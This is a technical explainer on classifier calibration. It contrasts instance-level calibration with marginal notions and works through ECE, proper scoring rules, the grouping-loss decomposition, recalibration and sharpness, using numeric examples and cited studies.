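# Instance-level versus marginal calibration of classifiers

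## What does it mean for a classifier to be calibrated?

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a predictor gives and how often the predicted events happen. The idea is older than machine learning. In 1920, Hallenbeck published a table of 123 rain forecasts in the *Monthly Weather Review*, grouped by probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49 percent (53 percent) and 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20 and 29 percent (23 percent). Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, reprint the table and note that calibration can be judged only over a large and varied set of forecasts, not for each one individually.

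A classifier sorts inputs, such as emails or X-ray images, into a fixed list of classes and usually gives a probability for each class. If a spam filter is calibrated in the usual sense, then, for example, 70 percent of the messages it gives a 70 percent chance of being spam turn out to be spam. That probability could still be too low for half of those messages and too high for the other half. Instance-level calibration is stricter and requires the probability to be right for each individual input.

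### An input, its label and two probabilities

Let x be an input, meaning everything the classifier receives about a case, and let Y be its label, one of K classes. The classifier turns x into a predicted probability f(x). With two classes, f(x) can be a single number, the probability of the positive class. With more classes, it is a vector of K probabilities that sum to one. The largest of these is the classifier's confidence, and the class it belongs to is the predicted label.

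The other quantity is the true conditional probability,

q(x) = P(Y = k | X = x), for each class k.

This is the share of class k among all cases in a stated population that have exactly the features in x. If a hospital's model receives only age and blood pressure, then q(x) for a 60-year-old patient with a pressure of 150 is the rate of the disease among all patients in that population with those two values. Adding a third measurement or changing the hospital would give a different q(x), and people have long disputed whether any one choice of group yields *the* probability for a patient. But once the features and the population are fixed, q(x) is a definite number, even if nobody knows it.

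Instance-level calibration at x means that f(x) = q(x). Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, state this condition for language tasks, where q(x) gives the share of people who would choose each label. Others, including Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020) in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, call it individual calibration. The condition can hold at some inputs and fail at others. An uncertain prediction can also satisfy it. If the features in x favor neither label, so that q(x) is 0.5, then 0.5 is the right output.

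In medical statistics, *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* distinguishes the risk among people with given predictors x from the risk among people with a given prediction. The two can differ when many different x receive the same prediction. The usual definitions of calibration all concern people (or emails, or images) with a given prediction.

### Three ways to group inputs by their predictions

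With more than two classes, there are three common definitions.

Confidence calibration looks only at the predicted label. For every confidence level c,

P(Y = predicted label | confidence = c) = c.

Among all inputs with confidence 0.7, the predicted label must be right 70 percent of the time. Guo and colleagues popularized this version in a 2017 study of overconfidence in neural networks.

Classwise calibration treats each class as its own yes-or-no question. Writing f_k(x) for the probability given to class k, the condition is

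P(Y = k | f_k(X) = p) = p, for every class k and every value p.

Multi-class calibration uses the whole vector. For every vector s that the classifier can produce,

P(Y = k | f(X) = s) = s_k, for every class k.

A classifier might give an image probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox. Confidence calibration groups this image with every image whose top class received 0.7, whichever class that was. Classwise calibration groups it separately with all images that received 0.7 for cat, all that received 0.2 for dog and all that received 0.1 for fox. Multi-class calibration groups it only with images that received exactly the vector (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

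Definitions of calibration differ in how they group inputs, but the check is otherwise the same. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View* (Kängsepp, Valk and Kull, 2022) makes this explicit for binary, per-class and confidence calibration. We choose an event (the predicted label is right, or the image shows a dog), collect the inputs that share a predicted probability for that event, and compare the probability with how often the event occurs among them. Multi-class calibration compares the probabilities and frequencies of all classes at once.

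Confidence calibration can be too weak because it considers only the highest predicted probability. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car's camera. One classifier outputs "no creature" 0.9, "person" 0.1 and "animal" 0, while another outputs "no creature" 0.9, "person" 0 and "animal" 0.1. A confidence check treats these outputs as identical, although a car might well have to act differently on them.

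All three definitions use x only through f(x), so testing them requires only the predictions and the labels. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, trace the principle that calibration should involve only the forecast and the outcome to the statistician A. P. Dawid. Multi-class calibration is the strongest notion that follows this principle. Kazantsev, Moulines and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, call all three notions marginal because none of them has to hold for a particular x, and Baan and colleagues use the word in the same way. Here, "marginal calibration" likewise means any notion that groups inputs by what the classifier predicted and compares averages within each group.

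### A classifier that passes every marginal check

A marginally calibrated classifier can still give individual inputs the wrong probability, as an artificial example shows. A population consists of 1,000 inputs, each labeled positive or negative. Half are kind A, with a true probability of 0.9 of being positive, and half are kind B, with a true probability of 0.5. The features in x reveal an input's kind but nothing else that helps predict its label. The classifier ignores the kind and outputs 0.7 for every input.

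Kind A contributes 450 positives and kind B contributes 250, so 700 of the 1,000 inputs are positive. (Real counts would vary slightly.) The classifier always predicts "positive" with confidence 0.7 and is right in 700 cases, so confidence calibration holds. Classwise calibration holds because the predicted probabilities for the positive and negative classes, 0.7 and 0.3, each match the frequency of that class. The classifier predicts the same vector, (0.7, 0.3), for every input, and the class frequencies match it, so multi-class calibration holds as well.

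Yet the output is wrong for all 1,000 inputs, because it is 0.2 too low for each input of kind A and 0.2 too high for each input of kind B. The errors cancel in the average, and the marginal definitions depend only on the average.

Whether a classifier is calibrated at the instance level depends on the features. If x did not reveal the kind, q(x) would be 0.7 for every input, and the same classifier would be calibrated at this level.

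### From one group to one group per input

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, put the weak and the strong notions on one scale. They start from a grouping function Φ, which assigns every input to a group. A classifier is calibrated with respect to Φ if, for every input and every class,

f_k(x) = P(Y = k | Φ(X) = Φ(x)).

A classifier is calibrated with respect to a grouping Φ if the probability it gives x for each class equals the frequency of that class in x's group. What this requires depends on how finely Φ groups the inputs. If Φ puts all inputs into one group, the calibrated classifier gives every input the overall class frequencies. If Φ(x) = x, each distinct input is its own group, and the predicted probabilities f(x) must equal the true class probabilities q(x).

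In the example of kinds A and B, a classifier that puts all inputs in a single group predicts 0.7 for every input. Grouping by kind gives predictions of 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B. Giving each input its own group leads to the same predictions as grouping by kind, because the probability depends only on the kind. Each classifier is calibrated with respect to its own grouping, and each also passes the marginal checks.

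Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove a general version of that last fact. For any function h of the input, a classifier that outputs the class frequencies among inputs with the same value of h is multi-class calibrated. The inputs that receive a given vector s may come from several groups, each with a different value of h, but the class frequencies in every such group are s, because that is how the classifier got its output. The class frequencies across all these inputs are therefore also s. So a prediction problem typically has infinitely many calibrated classifiers, from the constant one that ignores the input to the ideal one that outputs q(x). Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) note in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that on a set of images that is half dogs and half cats, a classifier that always outputs 0.5 is calibrated but not very useful.

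Where does confidence calibration sit on the scale? Nalisnick and colleagues place it between the ends, with the confidence itself as the grouping function. Strictly, their formula then fits only the single event that the predicted label is right, because two inputs with the same confidence can have quite different vectors. The authors note that the formula presumes a classifier whose output depends on the group alone, and they add a looser definition for other cases. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) has a version that avoids the difficulty. It keeps the grouping by prediction and adds a further variable A:

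P(Y | f(X), A) = f(X).

If A is empty, this is multi-class calibration. If A is a person's sex or race, it is calibration within each sex or race. If A is the whole input X, it is instance-level calibration. Intermediate conditions are also possible, such as multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection.

*On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) describes grouping by the prediction as the default that results from training by minimising a loss. This default is odd in one respect, because the classifier's own outputs determine the groups, so a classifier that makes few distinctions is tested on few groups. The constant classifier in the example has to match only one average, while a classifier that separated A from B would have to match two.

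### How the marginal notions are ordered

A classifier that is calibrated at every input satisfies all three marginal notions, because averaging correct probabilities over a group of inputs gives the correct frequency for that group. Multi-class calibration implies the other two. Inputs with a predicted probability of 0.2 for dog may have different probability vectors, but under multi-class calibration the share of dogs is 0.2 among the inputs with each vector, and therefore 0.2 among all these inputs. The same reasoning applies to confidence calibration.

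A classifier can be both confidence calibrated and classwise calibrated without being multi-class calibrated. Vaicenavicius and colleagues construct an example with three classes and six equally common predictions, the orderings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. When the output is (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), class 1 never occurs, and when the output is (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), class 1 occurs in 20 percent of cases. The average is 10 percent, as the classwise definition requires. The errors cancel as they do between kinds A and B, but here the two groups have different prediction vectors, so the multi-class check can separate them.

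Between confidence and classwise calibration the literature is less careful. A recent introduction, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), ranks the notions as "Confidence < Classwise < Multiclass". Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, also treats the classwise version as more restrictive than the confidence version. Silva Filho and colleagues call the three notions increasingly strong as well, but they attach a footnote with a classifier that is classwise calibrated and not confidence calibrated. It has 40 inputs in four groups of ten:

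| Predicted vector | Actual labels (class 1, 2, 3) | Confidence | Predicted label correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 4, 2, 4 | 0.4 | 4 of 10 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 3, 4, 3 | 0.4 | 3 of 10 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) | 5, 5, 0 | 0.6 | 5 of 10 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 2, 7, 1 | 0.6 | 7 of 10 |

The classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.4 in the second and third rows, and 3 + 5 = 8 of those 20 inputs, or 40 percent, belong to it. It gives class 1 a probability of 0.3 in the first and fourth rows, and 4 + 2 = 6 of those 20 inputs, or 30 percent, belong to it. The probabilities for classes 2 and 3 also match their frequencies. But in the first two rows, where the confidence is 0.4, the predicted label is right for 4 + 3 = 7 of 20 inputs, an accuracy of 35 percent. The classwise check of class 1 at 0.4 averages the second row with the third, while the confidence check leaves out the third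 row because class 1 is not the top class there.

The gap is only five percentage points, and Silva Filho and colleagues call such cases rare, but these cases still rule out the simple ranking. Resin and colleagues list which implications between these notions hold and use worked examples to show that no others do. Multi-class calibration implies both weaker notions, and neither of those implies the other.

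Failures in the opposite direction are easier to produce. Resin and colleagues give the example of a classifier that always outputs (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) when the true class frequencies are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Its confidence is 0.4 and its accuracy is 40 percent, so it is confidence calibrated, but its probabilities for classes 2 and 3 are both off by 0.2, and it predicts class 1 although class 2 is the most common. Gupta and Ramdas (2021) point out in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* that the confidence of such a classifier can also be badly wrong whichever class it predicts, because the definition pools the classes. They propose grouping predictions by both predicted class and confidence.

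With two classes, the classwise and multi-class notions coincide, because one probability fixes the other. Confidence calibration can hold when these two fail, although both Vaicenavicius and colleagues and Silva Filho and colleagues state that it coincides with them. Suppose 100 inputs receive 0.7 for the positive class and 90 of them are positive, while another 100 receive 0.3 and 50 of them are positive. The confidence is 0.7 in all 200 cases, and the predicted label is right in 90 + 50 = 140 of them, or 70 percent. Confidence calibration therefore holds, but neither 0.7 nor 0.3 matches the frequency of positives among the inputs that received it. The difference matters in practice because people report both kinds of check for binary problems under one name.

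Multi-class calibration is the strongest of the three, but many studies check only confidence calibration, mostly because that takes less data. Checking confidence calibration requires a single reliability diagram, which is a plot of observed frequency against predicted probability. Checking classwise calibration requires one diagram per class, and checking multi-class calibration requires enough inputs for every vector the classifier produces. Even if one rounds all probabilities to steps of 0.1, there are 66 possible vectors for three classes and 92,378 for ten.

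### The expected calibration error

Real classifiers are never exactly calibrated, so researchers measure by how much they miss. The usual number is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Since a classifier seldom produces exactly the same confidence twice, one first divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and then compares averages within each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|.

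Here N is the number of test inputs, n_m is the number that fall into bin m, and the sum runs over all bins. The same formula works for a binary classifier, with the frequency of positives in place of accuracy, or for each class separately.

Silva Filho and colleagues work through a toy problem with 30 inputs, three classes and five equal-width bins, the lowest of which is empty. The arithmetic is easiest in counts, because n_m times the gap in a bin equals the difference between the sum of the bin's confidences and its number of correct labels.

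| Confidence | Inputs | Sum of confidences | Correct labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.2, up to 0.4 | 7 | 2.67 | 3 | 0.33 |
| above 0.4, up to 0.6 | 10 | 5.60 | 3 | 2.60 |
| above 0.6, up to 0.8 | 11 | 8.30 | 5 | 3.30 |
| above 0.8 | 2 | 1.90 | 2 | 0.10 |

The differences add up to 6.33, and dividing by 30 gives an ECE of about 0.21. The classifier's confidence is off by 21 percentage points on average, and nearly all of that error is overconfidence in the two middle bins.

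When a language model states its confidence as a number, the answers it gives a single rating can be enough to show miscalibration. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models to answer test questions and rate their certainty from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was correct on 85 percent of the answers it rated 95, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 percent of those it rated 100. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available values, which leaves most bins sparse or empty and makes the ECE less reliable.

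Binning distorts the ECE in two opposing ways. The first is that errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose one bin holds 100 inputs with confidence 0.65, of which 75 are correct, and 100 inputs with confidence 0.75, of which 65 are correct. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although confidence differs from accuracy by 0.10 in each group. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error. They also show that for any choice of bins there is a population in which the binned error is 0 while the true error is at least 0.49. In their experiments, an image classifier tested on ImageNet had a measured error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but using finer bins, they found that the true error was at least twice that.

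The other problem is chance. If a perfectly calibrated classifier assigns confidence 0.7 to all ten inputs in a bin, seven correct labels would give a gap of zero, but the number will often be five, six or eight. Because the formula takes absolute values, these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. The expected gap in such a bin is about 0.11, and it falls to about 0.01 with 1,000 inputs. Bins with few inputs therefore inflate the ECE, while wide bins hide error. This is why Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) write in *V-ECE* that the ECE tends to overestimate the calibration error, while Kumar and colleagues warn that it underestimates it. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) lists both effects.

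Choosing the number of bins therefore involves a trade-off. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, calculates it for models that predict a continuous quantity, where the check is somewhat different. With 5,000 test cases, an average error of about 0.127 that swings back and forth 50 times across the range, and a tolerance of 0.1 for the sum of the two kinds of testing mistake, the theory allows at most 303 bins. Using far fewer would average the swings away. For classifiers, Berta and colleagues avoid bins. They fit a correction to the classifier's outputs on some of the labelled data, then measure how much it improves a suitable score on the rest. If the classifier is already calibrated, the correction has nothing to improve. The measured improvement is an estimate of the calibration error, and in expectation it never exceeds the true value.

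These repairs matter for anyone who reports an ECE, but they do not solve the problem in the example of kinds A and B. Finer bins can only separate inputs with different scores, such as 0.65 and 0.75, so a classifier that gives both kinds 0.7 still has an ECE of zero with any number of bins. Silva Filho and colleagues note that every measure of this kind takes its best value when a classifier always outputs the overall class frequencies, and they advise reporting a proper scoring rule alongside it. A proper scoring rule is a score for probabilities, such as the Brier score (the squared distance between prediction and outcome), whose expected value is best when the forecaster gives the true probabilities.

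### Names that mean different things

The terminology is inconsistent across papers. Resin and colleagues complain of "a perplexing variety of names". The table lists the common ones.

| Notion | Inputs in one group share | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | the confidence | perfect calibration, top-label calibration |
| Classwise calibration | the probability for class k | marginal calibration |
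| Multi-class calibration | the whole predicted vector | auto-calibration; canonical, joint, full, distribution or strong calibration |
| Instance-level calibration | all features | individual, pointwise or ideal calibration; strong calibration in medical statistics |

"Top-label calibration" can also mean Gupta and Ramdas's stricter version, which uses separate groups for each predicted class. "Strong" is even more ambiguous. In machine learning it usually means multi-class calibration, which is still a marginal notion. In medical statistics, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models*, use it for risks that are right for every combination of patient characteristics, which their abstract places "only in utopia". Nalisnick and colleagues use "pointwise calibrated" to mean calibrated with respect to the chosen grouping function, however coarse,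 and call f(x) = q(x) "ideal".

"Marginal calibration" has at least three other meanings. Kumar and colleagues define a "marginal calibration error" that measures classwise calibration. Nalisnick and colleagues use the term only for a single group, where every input receives the overall class frequencies. Resin and colleagues explain that, in the forecasting literature, a forecast is marginally calibrated if its average matches the overall frequency of each outcome. Medical statisticians call a similar requirement mean calibration or calibration-in-the-large.

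The forecasters' definition is much weaker than any definition that groups inputs by their prediction. Suppose a classifier in the example mixed up the two kinds, giving 0.5 to every input of kind A and 0.9 to every input of kind B. Its average output would be 0.7 and 70 percent of the inputs would be positive, so forecasters would call it marginally calibrated. But only 50 percent of the inputs that received 0.9 would be positive, compared with 90 percent of those that received 0.5.

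## How wrong can a calibrated classifier be on individual inputs?

A calibrated classifier's predicted probability can be off by almost 1 on individual inputs, as long as such errors are rare. Suppose it gives 0.99 to 1,000 inputs, of which 990 are certain to be positive and 10 are certain to be negative. The prediction is calibrated because 99 percent of the inputs are positive, but it is off by 0.99 for the 10 negative ones. Calibration limits how many such inputs there can be. Since the true probabilities in the group must average 0.99, at most 2 percent of them can be 0.5 or lower.

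The limit is much looser for less extreme predictions. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated cancer-risk classifier that assigns 0.6 to a group of people. Everyone in one subgroup has cancer, and 20 percent of the other do. If the subgroups are equally large, the average is 0.6 and the prediction is off by 0.4 for every person.

The ECE is zero in both cases. To detect these errors, we need a metric that depends on each input's true probability.

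### Proper scoring rules

Under a proper scoring rule, reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty. The rule is strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected penalty.

Some natural penalties are lower on average for an exaggerated prediction than for the true probability. One example is the absolute difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. If the true probability is 0.7, the penalty for predicting 0.7 is 0.3 in 70 percent of cases and 0.7 in the rest, or 0.42 on average. The average penalty for predicting 1 is only 0.30. The Brier score squares the difference, which lowers the average penalty for predicting 0.7 to 0.21 and leaves the average for predicting 1 at 0.30.

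In general, if the true probability is q and the prediction is p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the prediction, and the squared distance is zero only when p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the label that occurred, is also strictly proper.

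(With several classes, the Brier score adds up the squared distances for all of them. For two classes that gives twice the value used here, so the figures below from papers that use the sum are halved.)

### Three parts of the loss

Averaging the formula over all inputs splits the expected Brier score into the average of (f(x) − q(x))² and the average of q(x)(1 − q(x)). The first part is the mean squared error in the individual probabilities, which is zero only for a classifier that is calibrated at the instance level. Kull and Flach (2015) call it epistemic loss in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*. The second part is the irreducible loss, which remains even if the classifier outputs q(x).

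Kull and Flach then divide the epistemic loss in two. Let c(x) be the frequency of positives among all inputs that receive the same prediction as x. For a binary label, multi-class calibration means that f(x) = c(x). Within a group of inputs with the same prediction, f and c are constant, while q can vary around its average, which is c. For each input,

(f − q)² = (f − c)² + (c − q)² + 2(f − c)(c − q).

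Over the group, the last term averages to zero, because f − c is constant and c − q averages to zero. The expected Brier score is therefore

E[(f − Y)²] = E[(f − c)²] + E[(c − q)²] + E[q(1 − q)],

or calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss. Kull and Flach prove that the same split holds for every strictly proper scoring rule, with a different measure of distance in place of the squared difference. Earlier work had already separated calibration loss from the sum of the other two, which is called refinement loss.

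Since c is the average of q within a group, the grouping loss is the variance of the true probability among inputs with the same prediction, averaged over all predictions. It is zero only if inputs that share a prediction also share a true probability.

In the running example, kinds A and B are equally common and have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The classifier that always outputs 0.7 has no calibration loss. Its grouping loss is 0.2² = 0.04, because both true probabilities are 0.2 away from their average of 0.7. The irreducible loss is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.17. The total loss is therefore 0.21.

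A second classifier distinguishes the two kinds but gives both slightly too high a probability, 0.95 for A and 0.55 for B.

| Output for A, B | ECE | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 0.95, 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.1725 |

The first classifier has the lower ECE, although it is off by 0.2 on every input and the second is off by only 0.05. The second has the better Brier score. The irreducible loss is the same for both, so the difference between their Brier scores comes entirely from errors in the individual probabilities.

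A single Brier score is harder to interpret. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that a score of 0.15 could belong to a classifier with ideal probabilities on a noisy problem or to one with poor probabilities on an easy problem. The same ambiguity affects a calibrated prediction of 0.7:

| True probabilities of the inputs given 0.7 | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for all | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
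| 0.9 for half, 0.5 for half | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 1 for 70 percent, 0 for 30 percent | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

For inputs that receive a calibrated prediction p, grouping loss and irreducible loss always add up to p(1 − p), which is also the largest possible grouping loss.

The irreducible loss is irreducible only for a given set of features. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows how it divides further when more information becomes available. Suppose a new measurement reveals that half the inputs of kind B have a true probability of 0.8 and the other half 0.2. Adding this measurement to x lowers the irreducible loss from 0.17 to 0.125 and raises the grouping loss of the constant classifier from 0.04 to 0.085, although the classifier's predictions have not changed.

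### Accurate, calibrated and wrong everywhere

A calibrated classifier can make large errors on individual inputs even when its accuracy is the best possible. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give an example of a classifier that outputs only two values, 0.2 and 0.7. Among the inputs that receive 0.7, the true probability varies but stays above 0.5 and averages 0.7. Among those that receive 0.2, it stays below 0.5 and averages 0.2. The classifier is calibrated because both averages match its outputs. It also predicts the more likely label for every input, so its accuracy is the best possible, but the probability it outputs is wrong for every input.

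Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 each predicted probability falls. The best label is the same whether the true probability is 0.51 or 0.99, so a classifier can confuse the two without losing accuracy. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.75 for a group in which half the inputs have a true probability of 1 and half have a true probability just above 0.5. It is almost exactly calibrated and no classifier could be more accurate, yet each prediction is off by about 0.25. Errors close to 0.5 are possible for rare inputs, for example if a few of the inputs that receive 0.99 have a true probability just above 0.5. Achieving the best possible accuracy rules out only errors that cross 0.5, and in practice we seldom know whether a classifier has achieved it.

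Perez-Lebel and colleagues also build a version that resembles a neural network. The last layer of a binary network computes a weighted sum of internal features and converts it into a probability. Some changes to these features leave the weighted sum, and therefore the prediction, unchanged. In this example, such changes raise the true probability in one direction and lower it by an equal amount in the opposite direction. The classifier remains calibrated however much the true probability varies, as long as it stays between 0 and 1. If it also stays on the same side of 0.5 as the prediction, the classifier has the best possible accuracy.

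Errors can cancel even without such exact symmetry, which is artificial. Recalibration makes them cancel by moving each prediction to the average true probability in its group, however widely those probabilities vary.

### What recalibration does to grouping loss

Recalibration usually replaces f(x) with g(f(x)), where g is a function fitted on held-out labels. Since g receives only the prediction, it gives the same output for any two inputs with the same prediction. If A and B both receive 0.7, they both receive g(0.7) after recalibration. The best single value for them is 0.7, which they already have, so more held-out data would not help.

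In an example from Kull and Flach, perfect recalibration improves two models but leaves both short of the best possible Brier score. The example has eight inputs with two features, and both models ignore the second feature. One model gives 0.9 to the first four inputs and 0.3 to the others, while the other gives 0.9 and 0.4. The actual frequencies are 0.75 and 0.5. Perfect recalibration moves both models to these frequencies, which lowers their Brier scores from 0.25 and 0.235 to about 0.219. The remaining gap to the best possible score of 0.1875 is grouping loss, because two of the first four inputs are certain positives and the other two have a true probability of 0.5, and only the second feature distinguishes them.

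Perez-Lebel and colleagues derive a general formula for the effect of recalibration:

new grouping loss = old grouping loss + average variance of c among inputs that now share a prediction.

If g is one-to-one, inputs that share a prediction after g is applied also shared one before. They therefore have the same c, so the added variance is zero and the grouping loss is unchanged. Temperature scaling is one-to-one because dividing the logits by a positive number never makes two different probability vectors equal. If g maps different predictions to the same value, the grouping loss rises unless those predictions had the same c.

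The second classifier in the running example illustrates both cases. A one-to-one adjustment that moves 0.95 to 0.9 and 0.55 to 0.5 removes the calibration loss and lowers the Brier score from 0.1725 to 0.17. Moving both values to 0.7 also removes the calibration loss, but it creates a grouping loss of 0.04 and raises the Brier score to 0.21. Both adjustments bring the ECE to zero, so someone who looked only at the ECE could not tell which one made the predictions worse.

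Merging nearby predictions adds little to the grouping loss of a calibrated binary classifier. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that sorting predictions into N equal-width bins adds at most 1/(4N²), or about 0.001 with 15 bins.

They also tested trained image classifiers before and after isotonic regression, a recalibration method that fits a non-decreasing step function. Recalibration reduced the estimated calibration loss of one network, ConvNeXt Tiny, from 0.017 to zero on drawings, toys and other renditions of familiar objects. The estimated lower bound on its grouping loss was 0.036 before recalibration and 0.039 after.

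Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in *CalArena*, using nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. They ranked the methods by how much they improved a proper scoring rule, because calibration error alone doesn't reflect damage to the classifier's ability to tell inputs apart. Smooth functions did better than methods that sort predictions into bins, probably partly because binning gives different predictions the same value. Bins also suffer from noisy frequency estimates.

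Recalibration can repair calibration loss but not grouping loss, so it makes sense to choose a model by its refinement loss and recalibrate it afterwards. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for deciding when to stop training. When they trained an image network, its calibration loss and refinement loss reached their minimums at different times, so stopping when the total loss was lowest minimized neither. They estimate the refinement loss as the loss that remains after temperature scaling.

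### Calibration and sharpness

Forecasters have long known that calibration alone does not make a forecast good. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) evaluates forecasts by the principle of maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the predicted distributions are. A binary classifier's predictions are sharper the closer they are to 0 or 1.

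In a slide presentation, Gneiting notes that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the observations. A classifier can therefore be sharp and badly wrong. In the running example, a classifier that outputs 1 for A and 0 for B is as sharp as possible, but its expected Brier score is 0.30, which is worse than always outputting 0.7.

In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues use the word for a quantity that does depend on the outcomes. For the Brier score, it is the average squared distance between c(x) and the overall frequency of positives, or in other words the variance of c. If a classifier is calibrated, this is simply the variance of its predictions. Sharpness in this sense has an exact relation to grouping loss:

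variance of q = sharpness + grouping loss.

The variance of q depends only on the population and the features, and is 0.04 in the running example. The constant classifier has a sharpness of 0 and a grouping loss of 0.04, while a classifier that separates A from B has a sharpness of 0.04 and no grouping loss. Any gain in sharpness therefore reduces grouping loss by the same amount, and a calibrated classifier is as sharp as possible only when it outputs q(x) for every input. Fully applying Gneiting and colleagues' principle would lead to instance-level calibration. But the variance of q is usually unknown, so we can tell which of two calibrated classifiers is sharper but not how far either is from the maximum.

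### Coarse groups and fine groups

Giving every input its own prediction could reduce grouping loss, but a classifier has to learn its probabilities from a limited number of labels.

Suppose we have n labeled examples of each kind in the running example and use the observed frequencies as predictions. Estimating A and B separately gives an average squared error of 0.17/n. Pooling them halves this error to 0.085/n but adds the grouping loss of 0.04, so separate estimates are better when n is at least 3. If the true probabilities were 0.72 and 0.68, however, the grouping loss would be only 0.0004, and separate estimates would be better only when n exceeded about 260.

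Decision trees face this choice directly. A tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, through a series of questions about their features, and it typically predicts the frequency of each class among the training examples in a leaf. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, compare three trees on a small artificial problem with known true probabilities:

| Tree | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Expected Brier score |
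|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leaf | 0 | 0.075 | 0.175 | 0.25 |
| Two leaves | 0.0025 | 0.0125 | 0.175 | 0.19 |
| Split until every leaf is pure | about 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.175 | 0.375 |

The tree with one leaf predicts 0.5 for every input. This is the true frequency, so the tree is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. A single split creates two groups with true frequencies of 0.75 and 0.25. The second tree estimates them as 0.8 and 0.2 from its few training examples, which gives it a small calibration loss but a much smaller grouping loss than the first tree. The third tree keeps splitting until each leaf contains training examples of only one class, so it predicts only 0 or 1 and has a very large calibration loss.

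The third tree also has a higher grouping loss than the second, although it has more leaves. Grouping loss depends on which inputs share a prediction, and the third tree predicts only 0 or 1, so its leaves form just two groups. These groups mix high and low true probabilities more than the two halves created by the second tree's single split.

Shaker and Hüllermeier found a similar pattern in random forests, which average the predictions of many trees. They trained forests on two overlapping clusters of points, one for each class, and limited the trees to a depth of two, four or eight splits. The forest with a depth of four was the best calibrated.

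Because the data were synthetic, each prediction could also be compared with its true probability. Another experiment varied the overlap between the clusters and the number of features, from 2 to 20. At intermediate overlap, the error in the individual probabilities grew with the number of features, yet the ECE tended to be lowest there.

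## Can calibration on a single input be checked when each input has one label?

If every input appears only once in the data, no finite set of labels can confirm that a classifier's probabilities are right for individual inputs without assumptions about the population. Suppose a classifier gives an email a 70 percent chance of being spam, and the email is spam. The true probability could have been 70 percent, but it could also have been 40 or 100 percent. The marginal checks pool inputs with the same prediction, but pooling can't show whether the probability is right for a single input unless we know how the true probabilities of different inputs are related.

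### Two worlds with the same data

Imagine a trillion possible inputs, all equally common, and two worlds that differ in how these inputs get their labels.

In the first world, every input has a true probability of 0.7 of being labeled 1, and its label is drawn afresh each time it appears.

In the second world, every input has a fixed label. Each label was drawn at random once, before anyone collected data, with probability 0.7 of being 1 and 0 otherwise. The true probability of a label of 1 is therefore 1 for about 70 percent of the inputs and 0 for the rest, and no visible pattern in the features separates the two groups.

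If we draw 10,000 labeled examples from one of the worlds, the probability that any input appears twice is about 1 in 20,000. If no input repeats, each label is independently 1 with probability 0.7 in both worlds. For example, the first three labels are 1, 1 and 0 with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 in either world. Every other sequence of labels also has the same probability in both, so no analysis of the data can tell the worlds apart.

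Consider a classifier that always outputs 0.7. In the first world, every input has a 0.7 probability of label 1, so the output is correct for every input. In the second, 70% of inputs always have label 1 and the rest always have label 0, so the output is off by 0.3 for inputs labeled 1 and by 0.7 for inputs labeled 0. The classifier's ECE is zero and its expected Brier score is 0.21 in both worlds. That score is all irreducible loss in the first world and all grouping loss in the second.

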